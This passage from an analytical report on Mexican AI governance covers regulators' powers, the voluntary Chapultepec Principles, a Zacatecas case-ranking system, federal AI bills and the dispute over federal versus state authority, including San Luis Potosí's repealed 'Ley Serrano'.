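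The CNA enforces the Federal Economic Competition Law. It can block a merger between AI companies, punish rivals that use a shared pricing model to fix prices, and act against a dominant company that shuts out competitors. COFECE came closest to an algorithm case with an inquiry into online marketplaces. In February 2024 its investigators provisionally concluded that sellers on Amazon and Mercado Libre could not tell how the sites chose which offer to feature. The commission closed the case in 2025 without ordering remedies. A competition authority can make an algorithm less opaque through such cases, but only where the opacity harms competition.

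The CRT has less authority over AI. It grants and supervises telecommunications and broadcasting concessions, so it could examine an operator that uses AI to manage traffic on its network. A chatbot developer that merely reaches its users through that network needs no concession, and the CRT has no general power to inspect its model.

### Consumers, banks, medicines and elections

Under the Federal Consumer Protection Law, Profeco has powers over advertising and dangerous products. It can also demand documents from suppliers, inspect their premises, fine them and bring class actions in the federal courts. A class action would suit a case in which an AI system does a little harm to each of many people, such as an airline chatbot that gives thousands of passengers the wrong refund. There is no well-known case in which Profeco has used any of these powers against an AI system.

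The CNBV, a deconcentrated body of the finance ministry with its own 1995 law, can inspect a bank's systems and order the bank to correct them. Under the 2018 law on financial technology, it can also let a company test a novel service on a limited number of customers for up to two years. This is about the closest Mexico comes to a supervised trial of an AI product before full release, but the company has to ask for it, and one that already has a licence can often skip the trial. Customers can complain about a bank's model to a different body, Condusef, which handles disputes with financial companies.

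Cofepris gets its powers from article 17 Bis of the General Health Law. Devices must be registered with it before they are sold, which puts it in a stronger position than the other regulators, and it can still order a device off the market after registration. Its most relevant step on AI so far is the 2021 manufacturing standard that covers medical software.

The National Electoral Institute (INE) is an autonomous body under article 41 of the Constitution, and it survived the 2024 reform. It can order parties and candidates to withdraw unlawful propaganda while a case is under way, and the Electoral Tribunal can then impose penalties. Existing rules against slander would cover a party's fake video of a rival confessing to a crime, and those on political violence against women would cover a sexual deepfake of a female candidate. The rules are much less effective against an anonymous account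 with no provable link to a campaign. INE has also used a WhatsApp chatbot, Inés, to answer voters' questions. The federal election of June 2027 will test how quickly INE can deal with AI-made video, which has become far cheaper and more convincing since the 2024 election.

### The Chapultepec Principles

CMS also reports that Mexico has no official AI guidelines. That is no longer accurate, since on 29 January 2026 SECIHTI and ATDT presented a Declaration of Ethics and Good Practices for the Use and Development of AI at the National Museum of Anthropology in Mexico City. SECIHTI and ATDT's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026) contains the whole text, which is short. Its ten principles are, in summary:

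1. AI must expand rights and never reduce them. Developers and users should keep checking whether a system's data and criteria reproduce inequalities such as those of gender or ethnic origin.
2. Every AI-assisted decision must have people who answer for it.
3. If nobody can explain a decision, nobody should automate it. People should be able to learn that a system supported a decision and, within reason, how it got there.
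4. Citizens, academics, communities and companies should take part in decisions about AI.
5. AI is valuable only if it brings well-being to everyone.
6. Public bodies should assess a system's social, territorial and environmental effects before and during its use.
7. Public AI infrastructure should serve the country's needs and strengthen its control over strategic technology.
8. Mexico needs stronger education and research to develop AI.
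9. AI should reflect the country's cultures and Indigenous languages.
10. Whoever handles data should ensure their quality, privacy and security.

SECIHTI and ATDT's launch statement, *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026), presents the declaration's principles for voluntary adoption by groups including government departments, autonomous bodies, companies and social organisations. The declaration is explicitly non-binding and has no penalties, deadlines, complaints procedure or body to monitor compliance.

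Some of the principles would have a large effect if they were binding. The third goes further than the data protection laws, which give people no right to an explanation. The sixth would extend assessment well beyond privacy. An importer who wanted to know why ATDT's customs model had picked out a shipment could cite the third principle to ATDT, which co-wrote it, but could not challenge a refusal in court on that basis alone.

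ATDT could give the principles some force without waiting for Congress. Since it already sets the rules for buying federal software, it could refuse a favourable technical opinion to any system whose supplier cannot explain its results or has not assessed its effects. This would bind only the federal government and its suppliers, but federal uses of AI are the ones for which the state is most directly responsible.

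The declaration offers little on AI safety in the narrower sense. It mainly addresses fair treatment, public participation and national control over technology. It covers cybersecurity, but not testing whether a model can help people cause serious harm or reporting incidents after a system fails.

### A case from the Zacatecas prosecutor's office

ATDT does not control software purchases by state bodies, some of which are already developing AI for sensitive work. The prosecutor's office in the state of Zacatecas has worked with researchers at Tecnológico de Monterrey to build a system that ranks criminal cases. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in unusual detail.

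In August 2024, the office had about 55,000 files still open from earlier years. It opens an average of 1,831 cases a month, closes 746 and settles 217 by other means, so the backlog grows by nearly 870 a month. The system covers the unit that receives complaints and handles the first stage of a case. Each week it estimates how likely each open case is to leave the unit within six months and lists the 300 most likely. Prosecutors can use the list to decide what to work on, or ignore it.

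The researchers trained several kinds of model on records from 2014 to 2024 and tested them on past data, giving each model only what the office knew at the time. The best model was right on about 74 per cent of its list, or some 220 of 300 cases. A random list would have had about 77 correct cases, and ranking cases by the usual closure rate for each type of crime did no better than chance.

That is a good prediction, but leaving the unit is a modest measure of success, because a case counts as finished if prosecutors can do nothing more with it or send it to another unit. The best predictor was how often a file had entered a unit in the past year, normally because of a transfer, so the model may be picking out files that would have moved without it. To find out, the team designed a randomised trial that takes the top 600 cases each week, prioritises half and leaves the rest to the normal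 process. After six weeks, the team would have about 1,800 cases in each group and would follow them for six months. The paper describes the trial as planned in one place and ongoing in another, and it reports no results.

The designers worry more about a second list, which contains the roughly 1,000 cases least likely to progress. The system marks those that may have passed the legal time limit for prosecution. Under the main method, the best model marked about 319 of these cases. How much the model contributes is hard to tell, because the paper gives two figures for a random selection, 230 in the text and 51 in a table. The marks are also approximate, because the database does not record the exact offence or the steps that interrupt the time limit. Sobrino and colleagues therefore insist that a lawyer check each file before anyone closes it.

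Most of the safeguards are inside the project, where the checks are done by the researchers who built the system and the prosecutor's office that wants to use it. Three of the paper's authors work for that office, including the state's attorney general. Prosecutors keep full discretion, supervisors check the case records every week, and technical staff compare them with the paper files every quarter. The team also found that performance varied more in small municipalities than in the state capital, and that property damage cases stood out among the types of crime. These checks are sensible, and many public bodies do less.

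Outside control is much weaker. The public-sector data law applies to the office, but an autonomous state body like this one is generally supervised by its own internal control office. The right to object to automated decisions does not help, because a prosecutor makes the final choice. The system fits several of the Chapultepec Principles fairly well, but they are voluntary.

The strongest external check comes from criminal procedure. If prosecutors shelve a case or decide not to prosecute, they must notify the victim, who has ten days to challenge the decision before a judge. The judge would review the prosecutor's reasons for closing that case. Checking whether the model repeatedly ranks certain kinds of victim lower would mean examining thousands of cases, and no outside authority is responsible for doing so.

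## What became of Mexico's AI strategies and bills since 2018?

President Enrique Peña Nieto's government presented an AI strategy for Mexico in March 2018, when few countries had one. This was nearly eight years before SECIHTI and ATDT launched the Chapultepec Principles. Since 2018, specialists have written two national agendas and legislators have filed more than a hundred bills that mention AI, but very little of this has become binding.

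### The 2018 strategy

The strategy was a short document from the president's digital strategy office. It drew on a British Embassy-funded study by the British consultancy Oxford Insights and the Mexican organisation C Minds. Its main tasks were to set up a group of ministries for AI governance, find out how government and industry used AI, consult the public on the study's recommendations, and keep experts and citizens involved so that the work would continue under the next government.

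Officials carried out part of this in November 2018, when they published principles for AI in federal bodies and a guide to assessing a system's impact. The guide came before the sixth Chapultepec Principle, which similarly covers assessing public systems before and during their use.

The strategy lapsed because it depended on an administration that was about to leave office. Peña Nieto launched it about three months before the July 2018 election, and no law obliged his successor to continue it. López Obrador took office that December with a policy of austerity and other priorities for technology. His government's digital strategy, published in the official gazette in September 2021, focused on internet access and the government's software.

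UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) found that Mexico had been active in international forums on AI in 2018, but that countries at a similar level of development had since moved ahead of it. It concluded that Mexico had no national digital strategy and "even less" one for AI. The first claim is too harsh, given the 2021 document, but the second is fair.

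### Two agendas from outside the government

IA2030Mx, a coalition formed in 2018 by companies, universities, public agencies and other groups, tried to keep AI policy under discussion. More than 400 people contributed to the national AI agenda it published in 2020. The coalition also wanted to adapt the OECD's AI principles to Mexico, according to Flores's *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*. It could not require ministries to adopt the agenda or the principles, and its website has since closed.

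Flores, a computer engineer at the Autonomous University of Baja California, blames austerity for keeping Mexico a user of foreign technology. The opening summary of her chapter describes a Mexican AI agency as "newly founded" in 2023, but Congress never created it. According to the main text, a deputy had only proposed the agency in a bill that October.

The second attempt began in Congress in April 2023, when the Senate and civil society groups set up the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), a working group led by Senator Alejandra Lagunes. Two months later, ANIA asked UNESCO to help assess the country. More than 250 people and organisations, including legislators, officials, companies and academics, took part in 18 discussion groups.

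Mexico scored far below the regional average on measures of government direction in the 2023 Latin American AI Index, which UNESCO cited. It received 2.78 points for vision and institutions, against an average of 33.68, and 8.33 for strategy, against an average of 35.41. These scores mostly measure whether a government has a current plan and consults people about it, so a country without a plan will score badly even if it has good researchers.

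Mexico did much better on privacy and access to information. It ranked second of 138 countries for its law on the right to information, although UNESCO found that open government was not yet a reality. The assessment gave much of the credit to INAI, the autonomous data protection institute, and suggested that Mexico could use the powers of INAI and the telecoms regulator IFT to govern AI. Within months, Congress voted to abolish both institutions.

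UNESCO recommended that Mexico map who works on AI, complete the legal framework, design the institutions and issue a national strategy. ANIA developed similar ideas in its Proposed National AI Agenda 2024–2030, whose dates match Sheinbaum's presidential term. According to Mexico Business News' *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals* (2025), the agenda has eight public policy recommendations with 56 actions, plus 29 recommendations on regulation, 14 on governance and three on evaluation indicators.

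It is unclear how many of the 56 actions have been carried out. The OECD's entry for the agenda, *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*, lists it as not evaluated. The federal government has since invested in training and computing, but for its own reasons. The digital literacy programme AcademIA, which had reached over 3,000 people by April 2025, can be more clearly credited to ANIA.

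That month, ANIA presented a report on its work to the new Senate AI commission. In it, ANIA listed low federal government participation and the effects of political transitions among the main obstacles, and asked to become a permanent advisory body. ANIA had been through one such transition when Lagunes's term ended in August 2024. The legislators who received the report said the next step would be a Mexican AI law, and the commission published its draft a year later.

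### 105 initiatives

The fullest count of federal AI bills comes from a 2026 review in the journal *Computers*. On 21 May 2025, the researchers searched the government's legislative database for initiatives containing the words "inteligencia artificial" and found 105. They excluded 56 that the database marked as rejected in committee, one that its sponsor had withdrawn and two with no retrievable text. Two reviewers then read the titles and summaries of the remaining 46 and judged 40 relevant. Two of those were duplicates, which left 38 bills, none of which Congress had approved.

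| Category | Bills | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 14 | Punish sexual deepfakes, fake audio or identity theft |
| Powers of Congress | 9 | Let Congress legislate on AI |
| Education | 4 | Teach AI in schools or train workers to use it |
| General regulation | 4 | Pass an AI law or ban certain uses |
| Health | 3 | Make developers register medical AI |
| Promotion of AI | 3 | Add AI to the law on science |
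| Intellectual property | 1 | Protect voice actors from cloning |

Criminal justice accounts for 37 per cent of the bills. Most of these would punish people who misuse AI tools, and few would require anything of the companies that make them. Some are badly drafted. A Morena bill on fake audio would protect only public figures, and a Green Party bill could treat computer-generated sexual images as sexual abuse even if no real person appears in them.

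Morena introduced the most ambitious bill on 30 April 2025. It has 29 chapters, and some of its articles appear twice. It would prohibit AI systems that help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger that AI safety institutes test for. It would also ban systems that stimulate "digital addictions", a phrase broad enough to cover most social networks.

Legislators presented these bills at a growing rate, with nine in the legislature of 2018 to 2021, 55 in the next, and 41 in the first eight and a half months of the current one, about three times the previous monthly rate. Practice Source's *New Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Mexico* gave a lower total in early 2025, over 60 bills since 2020, but it counted bills that sought to regulate AI, while the database search included any bill that used the phrase.

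In December 2025, the Green Party senator Guerra (2025) proposed AI courses at every level of education. Two months later, the Morena senator Karina Ruiz proposed a complete national AI law, the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz, 2026). Its explanatory statement lists algorithmic bias and the loss of human control among the risks of AI.

Congress has also begun to pass narrower measures. The reform on performers' voices and images became law in May 2026, making the smallest category in the review the first to produce results. Performers had a specific complaint and a clear remedy, and Congress could add that remedy to existing laws without creating a new authority. Among the justice proposals, the text on AI-made sexual images has so far won only the deputies' support.

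### Problems with the review

The review is a reliable guide to what legislators had proposed by May 2025, but some of its conclusions need correcting. One is that no bill aligns with frameworks such as the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The review itself quotes a Morena bill from November 2024 that would have prohibited:

- subliminal techniques that change a person's behaviour in a harmful way;
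- systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age or disability;
- social scoring by public authorities;
- police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing children or preventing a terrorist attack.

The Mexican bill's list of banned practices is very close to the EU's, including the exceptions. The wording follows the European Commission's first proposal, from 2021, which the drafters seem to have copied when it was already out of date. For instance, the bill bans social scoring only by or for public authorities, a limit that the EU had removed by the time it adopted the AI Act in 2024.

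Other bills also borrowed from Europe. One from the conservative PAN penalises tools built on facial images collected indiscriminately from the internet, much as the final EU AI Act does. A Green Party bill sorts systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, but reserves the high-risk category for uses by the police and armed forces, so a hospital's diagnostic software would not count as high-risk.

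The reviewers are right in a narrower sense, because the Mexican bills mostly took the EU's bans and vocabulary without the duties it places on developers. In the EU, the bans are a small part of a system that also requires developers to assess risks, keep technical records and monitor products after sale, and lets authorities check compliance.

The recommendations also rely on abolished institutions. The reviewers want to strengthen INAI and the competition commission COFECE so that they can supervise some aspects of AI. INAI had closed two months before the database search. The reviewers were still checking web links in mid-February 2026, after COFECE's successor, the Comisión Nacional Antimonopolio, had approved its plan for the year on 23 January (*Programa Anual de Trabajo 2026*, 2026). The advice still makes sense if it is applied to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and the new commission.

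The review also understates the existing law. Its reference for the private-sector data protection law dates from February 2025, a month before Congress replaced that law with one that lets people object to automated decisions. It excludes a bill on platform workers as irrelevant, but Congress had already passed a platform reform in December 2024 that requires companies to explain how they use algorithms to manage workers. A search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some of these rules because a law can regulate an algorithm without using the phrase.

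### Why the bills fail

Most bills fail without anyone voting against them. Under the Chamber of Deputies' rules, a committee normally has 45 days, with a possible extension, to report on an ordinary bill, and the chamber can discard the bill when that time runs out. The database labels the 56 failed bills *desechado* ("discarded"), which can refer to bills that ran out of time as well as those deliberately rejected. The figure is therefore weak evidence that committees considered the ideas and disliked them.

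Elections also contribute to bills being discarded. All 500 seats in the Chamber of Deputies are up for election every three years, and new deputies have little reason to finish the work of members who have left. The review does not break down the 56 discarded bills by legislature, but most probably came from the two legislatures that had ended, since those produced 64 of the 105 initiatives.

Some bills still listed as pending may be dead in practice because the law they would amend no longer exists. In 2021, a deputy from the party Movimiento Ciudadano proposed adding AI to the science law. Congress replaced that law in 2023 and he had to write a new version of his bill, but the database still listed the original as pending in 2025. The Morena bill with the European list of bans would have amended the telecommunications law and relied on the IFT, neither of which still exists.

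Legislators also duplicate each other's work. Between 6 February and 30 April 2025, members of four parties presented nine proposals to let Congress legislate on AI. Seven had nearly the same text, and Morena and PAN each presented one on 20 March. At least four other bills would rewrite the same criminal code article on sexual images. Presenting a bill takes a legislator very little effort and earns some publicity, while merging the nine texts would mean sharing the credit.

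The nine proposals broadly agree on the aim, so opposition to the idea is an unlikely explanation for their failure. Practice Source expected the best placed of them to move quickly because its sponsor, Ricardo Monreal, led the Morena deputies and its text fitted Sheinbaum's digital strategy. It would have given Congress 180 days to pass a general AI law. Instead, another Morena deputy presented a new initiative in August 2026 to give Congress the same power.

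Doubts over the federal Congress's power to legislate on AI hold back the other bills as well. Practice Source points out that companies could challenge an AI law in court more easily if the Constitution does not clearly grant that power. A cautious committee therefore has a defensible reason to wait for the constitutional amendment, which is also still pending.

### A law without a strategy?

On 22 September 2026, specialists at a debate at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) warned that Congress was moving towards a general AI law while the country still lacked a national vision for the technology. Navarrete Lezama (2026) reported the discussion in *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional*. Salma Jalife, president of Centro México Digital, said that Mexico had to decide what role it wanted in AI. She pointed to a lack of investment and infrastructure,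 and questioned writing rules before understanding the systems they would govern. Her colleague Alberto Farca called for separate strategies for health, education and industry, and for better use of public data.

Jalife's objection to regulating first is only partly convincing. A country needs to know what it wants from AI before it decides which industries to support or where to build data centres. But it can require a lender to explain why it rejected an applicant, or a developer to report a dangerous failure, before it has settled any of that.

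The legislators at the debate wanted a general law but disagreed on how much it should contain. Senator Zapata Bello defended a flexible law based on principles, which would separate risky systems from those that could be left to self-regulation. Deputy Hugo Luna Vázquez preferred a short law that would serve as a "flight plan", with the details left to reforms in fields such as health and finance. Zapata Bello also proposed that the law require the state to issue a national AI strategy. This would address the weakness of the 2018 document, since a new president could change the strategy but could not lawfully go without one, although the requirement would not guarantee funding to carry the strategy out.

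The government could reply that it already has a strategy. It presented a National AI Plan in April 2026, although few people noticed until September. The plan aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology companies, and according to Aristegui Noticias it includes:

- about 6 billion pesos for a national supercomputer, Coatlicue, with construction due to start in June;
- a public AI training centre whose first intake was 10,000 students;
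- 7 million dollars to modernise a government data centre in Aguascalientes, with a second site planned in Tulancingo.

The training centre relies on an alliance with 14 global technology companies, which shows how hard that independence will be to achieve. Progress on the other projects is difficult to measure. In late July, after construction was due to start, SECIHTI (2026) still listed Coatlicue's development among the initiatives the government was promoting. *Sheinbaum presenta proyecto del laboratorio nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Martinez, 2025) reported that Sheinbaum had also presented a project for a National AI Laboratory in April 2025, to bring specialists together on scientific strategies. Flores notes that Mexico had founded a laboratory of that name in 1990 but later renamed it because few people understood what AI was.

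In his newspaper column *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)*, the legal scholar Pedro Salazar (2026) called the plan well structured and realistic about what Mexico has, and thought it could become the basis for future regulation. He also noted that it is neither a law nor a decree and has no mechanism for putting it into effect. He wrote that the plan had been available for months but attracted attention only once the president decided that it should. This makes it vulnerable in the same way as the 2018 strategy, although it has more money behind it and Sheinbaum's term runs until 2030.

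Hora Cero's column *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) described the country's "first" national strategy as late and too full of promises. The strategy is the first only if the 2018 document is not counted. The column also cited the 2025 edition of the Latin American index, in which Mexico ranked eighth of 18 countries with 47.03 points out of 100, slightly above the regional average of 42.63 but 23.5 points behind Chile.

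The warnings at UNAM were right that Mexico has no binding AI strategy, but they went too far if they meant that it had no plan at all. The plan's low profile lends them some support, since AI policy specialists were still asking for a national vision five months after the government presented one.

*Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* (Uribe, 2026) reports that two days after the debate, Sheinbaum called for a discussion with experts and citizens about the effects of AI and opposed banning it. She did not answer the specialists directly. Representatives of various sectors will also take part in her 2027 forums on regulating AI, according to *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027* (El Imparcial, 2026).

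Any bill that is in the Chamber of Deputies by then could run out of time. Mexico elects a new chamber in June 2027, and the current deputies leave at the end of August. If the forums last into the summer, the deputies will have almost no time to turn the results into law. The Senate draft faces less risk because the senators serve until 2030.

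## Who may regulate AI, the federal Congress or the states?

Congress can pass a general AI law only if the Constitution gives it the power to do so. Article 73, which lists the powers of Congress, does not mention AI, and Article 124 reserves to the states and Mexico City every power that the Constitution does not expressly grant to federal officials. If none of the subjects in Article 73 covers AI, only the states and Mexico City may regulate it.

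### The argument that Congress already has the power

Section XVII of Article 73 of the Constitution lets Congress pass laws on "information and communication technologies", as well as broadcasting, telecommunications, the internet and the post. AI systems fit the ordinary meaning of these terms because they are software and most people use them over the internet. Constitutions rarely name individual technologies, and Congress did not need an amendment to legislate on each new kind of computer program.

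Other parts of Article 73 give Congress power over commerce, banking, labour, copyright, health and the personal data that companies hold. Congress has already used its powers over labour and copyright to regulate AI, passing the 2026 reform on performers' voices without a constitutional amendment. It could probably regulate much of what private companies do with AI in the same way, one sector at a time.

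### The argument that an amendment must come first

A 2013 reform of telecommunications and broadcasting added the words on information technology to section XVII. Read in that context, they cover networks and access to them. If they covered everything people do with software, Congress could use them to take over almost any state responsibility, since schools, police forces and hospitals all use software. The Supreme Court has let states regulate activities that depend on the internet. In 2017, for example, it upheld Yucatán's rules for ride-hailing apps.

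Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, argues that the gap in Article 73 gives the states grounds to pass their own AI laws. She expects this to produce different definitions, authorities and penalties across the country, although a system built in one state can affect people in all the others. These problems are a good reason to want national rules, but they do not show that Congress already has the power to write them.

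Even if AI counts as an information technology, the present wording of Section XVII supports a federal law on companies much better than a general law that binds the states. General laws normally rest on clauses that require Congress to divide up a shared subject, such as the environment clause, which lets Congress establish the "concurrence" of the three levels of government.

Congress faced a similar choice over data protection. In 2009 it amended Article 73 to give itself power over personal data held by private parties, and in 2010 it passed the first data protection law for the private sector. It could have relied on its power over commerce, but the amendment made the law much harder to challenge.

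A constitutional amendment is the safer route to a general law, because state governments and companies could challenge a law that Congress passed without one.

### How the proposed amendments differ

One of the nine amendments from early 2025 came from Imelda Sanmiguel, a senator for the conservative party PAN. Her *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto* (Sanmiguel Sánchez, 2025) would add "inteligencia artificial" to the list in section XVII. She explains that the previous legislature had already debated whether the federation had power over AI, and that it was better to "dispel any doubt". She wants a broad and flexible law that leaves the details to administrative rules, because the technology changes within months.

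Unlike Ricardo Monreal's proposal, which belongs to the same group of nine, Sanmiguel's sets no deadline for a general AI law. Its only transitional article sets the date the amendment would take effect.

Gabriela Jiménez's initiative of August 2026 refers instead to "the use and implementation" of AI systems, according to Vanguardia. This wording could be narrower than Sanmiguel's. Suppose Congress required developers to let the government test a frontier model before its release. The requirement would clearly concern AI under Sanmiguel's text, but under Jiménez's a developer could argue that nobody was using or implementing the model yet. A court might reject that argument, since testing before release helps make later use safe, but legislators could avoid the problem by adding "development" to the text.

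Neither text, as published or reported, requires Congress to share authority over AI with the states. Sanmiguel says her amendment would clarify which powers belong to the federation and which to the states, but adding AI to a list of federal subjects does not divide authority over it. According to La Verdad, Jiménez plans to ask the state legislatures for their opinions on a general law once the amendment has passed. Consulting them would be politically useful, but the amendment would still lack a clause requiring Congress to share authority. The 2025 amendment on extortion is a better model because it expressly gave Congress the power to pass a general law.

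### Where the reform stands

Jiménez presented her initiative to the Permanent Commission, the group of 37 legislators that meets while Congress is in recess. The initiative still has to go through the whole amendment process, and there were no reports of progress by early December.

La República reported in September that a group of deputies wanted to pass a constitutional reform before acting on AI. This reform is most likely Jiménez's initiative, which she had presented five weeks earlier and which also puts an amendment first and a general law afterwards.

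Meanwhile, the Morena deputy Claudia Rivera Vivanco asked her colleagues to start work on a dictamen for her own AI bill, which includes privacy and transparency rules, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*. On 6 October, Pedro Haces, also a Morena deputy, said that the chamber would set up a commission on AI regulation within two weeks, as Domínguez (2026) reported in *Alistan comisión para limitar atrocidades humanas de la IA*. The commission can study the question, but it cannot give Congress a power that Congress lacks under the Constitution.

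The AI amendment appears to be a low priority. Melgar (2026), in *Acumula la Cámara de Diputados pendientes en delitos cibernéticos*, listed AI among the chamber's unfinished business in August and noted that the president's own initiatives dominated its work. The procedure itself does not explain the delay. In September 2024, the governing majority took its judicial reform from a first vote in the Chamber of Deputies to publication in 11 days, and Morena and its allies also control most state legislatures.

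### President Sheinbaum's position

Sheinbaum has moved from concern about young people to support for regulating AI in general. In mid-June 2026 she proposed a debate on regulation in the context of children's and teenagers' heavy screen use, according to Pulso San Luis' *Sheinbaum propone debate para regular IA en México*. By the end of the month she was promising a process that would cover AI and social media without leading to censorship, as Mercado (2026) reported in *Sheinbaum va por regular uso de IA y redes sociales*.

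Sheinbaum has been cautious about criminal law. On 19 June she called penalising the use of AI "a very thin line" (Navarrete Lezama, *Penalizar uso de IA es una línea muy delgada*, 2026). In July she added that the aim was not to ban things for the sake of it (Novedades de Tabasco, *Sheinbaum habla sobre la regulación de la IA*, 2026). Many legislators, by contrast, have proposed AI bills that would create new crimes.

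According to Periódico Zócalo's *‘Es indispensable regular la IA’*, on 3 December she extended the subject to "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This was closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than her earlier remarks about screens.

Her statements cover what Mexico should regulate and when, but not which level of government should do it. The 2027 forums could settle that question early, because an amendment can go through Congress while specialists are still discussing the content of the law. If legislators wait for the forums to end before starting on the amendment, the general law will arrive much later.

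### What the states have done

State legislators have presented about 200 AI initiatives and approved 39, or about one in five, according to El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026). Congress, by contrast, had approved none of the 38 federal bills in the *Computers* review. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because each depends on what it treats as an AI bill. A new paragraph in a criminal code and a complete AI law would each count as one approved initiative.

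El Imparcial reported that only two states define AI, so Flores Alcántara's fear of dozens of competing definitions has not come true so far. The more immediate problem is that states use the term without defining it. The lack of a definition does little damage in a law that promotes AI courses, but in a criminal code it can decide whether someone goes to prison, because the Constitution requires offences to be exact. Phone cameras use AI to sharpen faces, and video editors use it to remove background noise, so without a definition a prosecutor could treat an ordinary edited video as the product of AI.

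### The San Luis Potosí case

In November 2025 the congress of San Luis Potosí, a state in north-central Mexico, tested the limits of state authority by adding AI offences to the state criminal code. The reform, nicknamed the Ley Serrano after the local deputy Héctor Serrano, added article 187 Ter and a new chapter (articles 272 Bis and 272 Ter) on the improper use of AI to cause "social alarm".

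The reform set a prison sentence of one to three years for using AI to simulate a real person's voice, image, gestures or identity without consent and for an improper purpose (Estrada, 2026, *Congreso de San Luis Potosí deroga la Ley Serrano*). This would cover a criminal who clones a woman's voice to ask her parents for money. It could also cover a comedian who makes a fake video of the governor, depending on how a judge interpreted "improper". "Social alarm" is just as open to interpretation, since a video about a real water shortage may also alarm people.

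The National Human Rights Commission (CNDH) challenged the reform before the Supreme Court in action of unconstitutionality 132/2025. This procedure lets certain public bodies challenge a new law directly, without waiting for it to harm someone. The CNDH can use it only against laws it considers to violate human rights, so it had to argue that the reform violated rights, not only the division of powers.

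The law stayed in force while the case was pending, and the state authorities arrested content creators under it (Pulso San Luis, *Se harían los ajustes correspondientes a 'Ley Serrano'*). The arrests made the legal dispute a public one. In early June 2026, critics presented a bill to repeal the offences, calling them a structural threat to freedom of expression (Pulso San Luis, *Presentan iniciativa para derogar tipos penales por uso de IA*). Later that month Article 19, which defends free expression, sent the Supreme Court an *amicus curiae* brief, a legal opinion from someone who is not a party to the case (Vázquez, 2026, *Articulo 19 interpone un amicus curiae*).

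Serrano replied that the law was valid until the Court decided otherwise and that anyone who misused AI would be a criminal, according to Pulso San Luis' *Ley Serrano, "vigente mientras la Corte no diga lo contrario"*. He was right that the law was valid, but that did not answer the complaint that the offences were too broad. GlobalMedia's *Congreso esperará fallo de la SCJN en reforma a la IA* reported that the state congress planned to leave the articles unchanged until the Court had ruled.

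Jorge Chessal, a local lawyer, argued that the state congress had no authority to legislate penalties for AI, according to Pulso San Luis' *Congreso debe tener cautela con ley contra la IA*. His argument is strongest if AI already falls under federal jurisdiction as an information technology. But states have broad powers over ordinary crimes such as fraud and threats, even when the offender uses a computer. A state could avoid much of the difficulty by passing a law that punishes harmful impersonation, whatever the method used, without mentioning AI.

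Chessal's position also creates a dilemma for legislators who want the amendment. If the states cannot regulate AI because it is a federal subject, Congress already has the power that the amendment would give it. If Congress lacks that power, Article 124 leaves the subject to the states, and San Luis Potosí was entitled to legislate as long as it respected people's rights.

The state congress unanimously repealed all three articles on 30 July, before the Court ruled, according to *‘Ley Serrano’: formalmente derogada* (Monsivais Preciado, 2026). The bills came from Governor Ricardo Gallardo Cardona, the deputy Jessica Gabriela López Torres and a group of citizens. Estrada reported that the session began at 8:30 instead of 10:00, which surprised some legislators. The repeal followed protests, according to *Congreso de San Luis Potosí deroga la Ley Serrano sobre inteligencia artificial* (Juarez,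 2026).

The repeal also affected people already facing charges. Pulso San Luis' *Avanza derogación de la "Ley Serrano"* reported that Guajardo, a local legislator, had said it would end prosecutions based on the offences. This is consistent with the general rule in Mexican criminal law that an accused person benefits from a later, more favourable law.

San Luis Potosí's repeal decree reserves the state congress's power to develop a comprehensive legal framework for AI and promises consultations with academics, companies and civil society. *Propone Gama crear Comisión Permanente de Inteligencia Artificial* (Monsivais Preciado, 2026) reports that in October a local politician, Gama, proposed a permanent committee on AI.

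No Supreme Court ruling on the case had been reported by early December. The Court normally closes an action of unconstitutionality when the challenged law no longer has any effect. It can make an exception for criminal laws, because a decision that strikes down an offence can apply retroactively. If it closes the case, Mexico will still have no ruling on whether states may create AI offences.

### What each outcome would mean

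The Court would need the votes of at least six of its nine justices to strike down the offences, and judges throughout the country would have to follow its reasoning. The effect on other states would depend on whether the Court based its ruling on rights or on powers. An amendment would go further, because it could change who has the power.

| Outcome | Effect on the states | Effect on a federal AI agency |
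|---|---|---|
| The Court closes the case | Their AI laws stay in force until someone challenges them | None |
| The Court finds the offences vague or harmful to free expression | They can still legislate on AI but must write narrower offences | None |
| The Court finds that AI is already a federal subject | Their AI laws become open to challenge | Congress could give it binding powers over companies without an amendment |
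| The Court finds that states may legislate on AI | More of them would probably do so | Companies could more easily contest its powers outside existing federal subjects |
| An amendment adds AI to section XVII | They could lose the subject, except for duties that Congress can validly leave to them | It could enforce one national law on companies |
| An amendment provides for a general law | They keep the duties that the general law gives them | It could also apply national standards to state bodies |

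Whether existing state laws survive would depend partly on the amendment's transitional articles. After Congress gained the power to pass a general law on kidnapping, the Supreme Court struck down state provisions on the same crime. By contrast, the 2009 data protection amendment kept state rules on private data in force until the federal law was ready. Without a similar clause, an AI amendment could remove state protections before Congress had replaced them.

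Congress can create an AI safety institute without settling who may regulate AI, because it can organise the federal administration by ordinary law, as it did when it set up ATDT. The institute could test models with their developers' consent, publish its findings and advise ministries without taking any power from the states.

The dispute matters much more for an AI regulator. Congress could already let one inspect a bank's credit model, since banking is a federal subject. But the system that ranks criminal cases in Zacatecas belongs to a state prosecutor's office, and adding two words to section XVII might not be enough to let a federal agency inspect it. For that, Congress would need an amendment that provides for a general law, and that law would have to give the federal agency a role in supervising state bodies.

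## What would the Senate's draft general AI law require?

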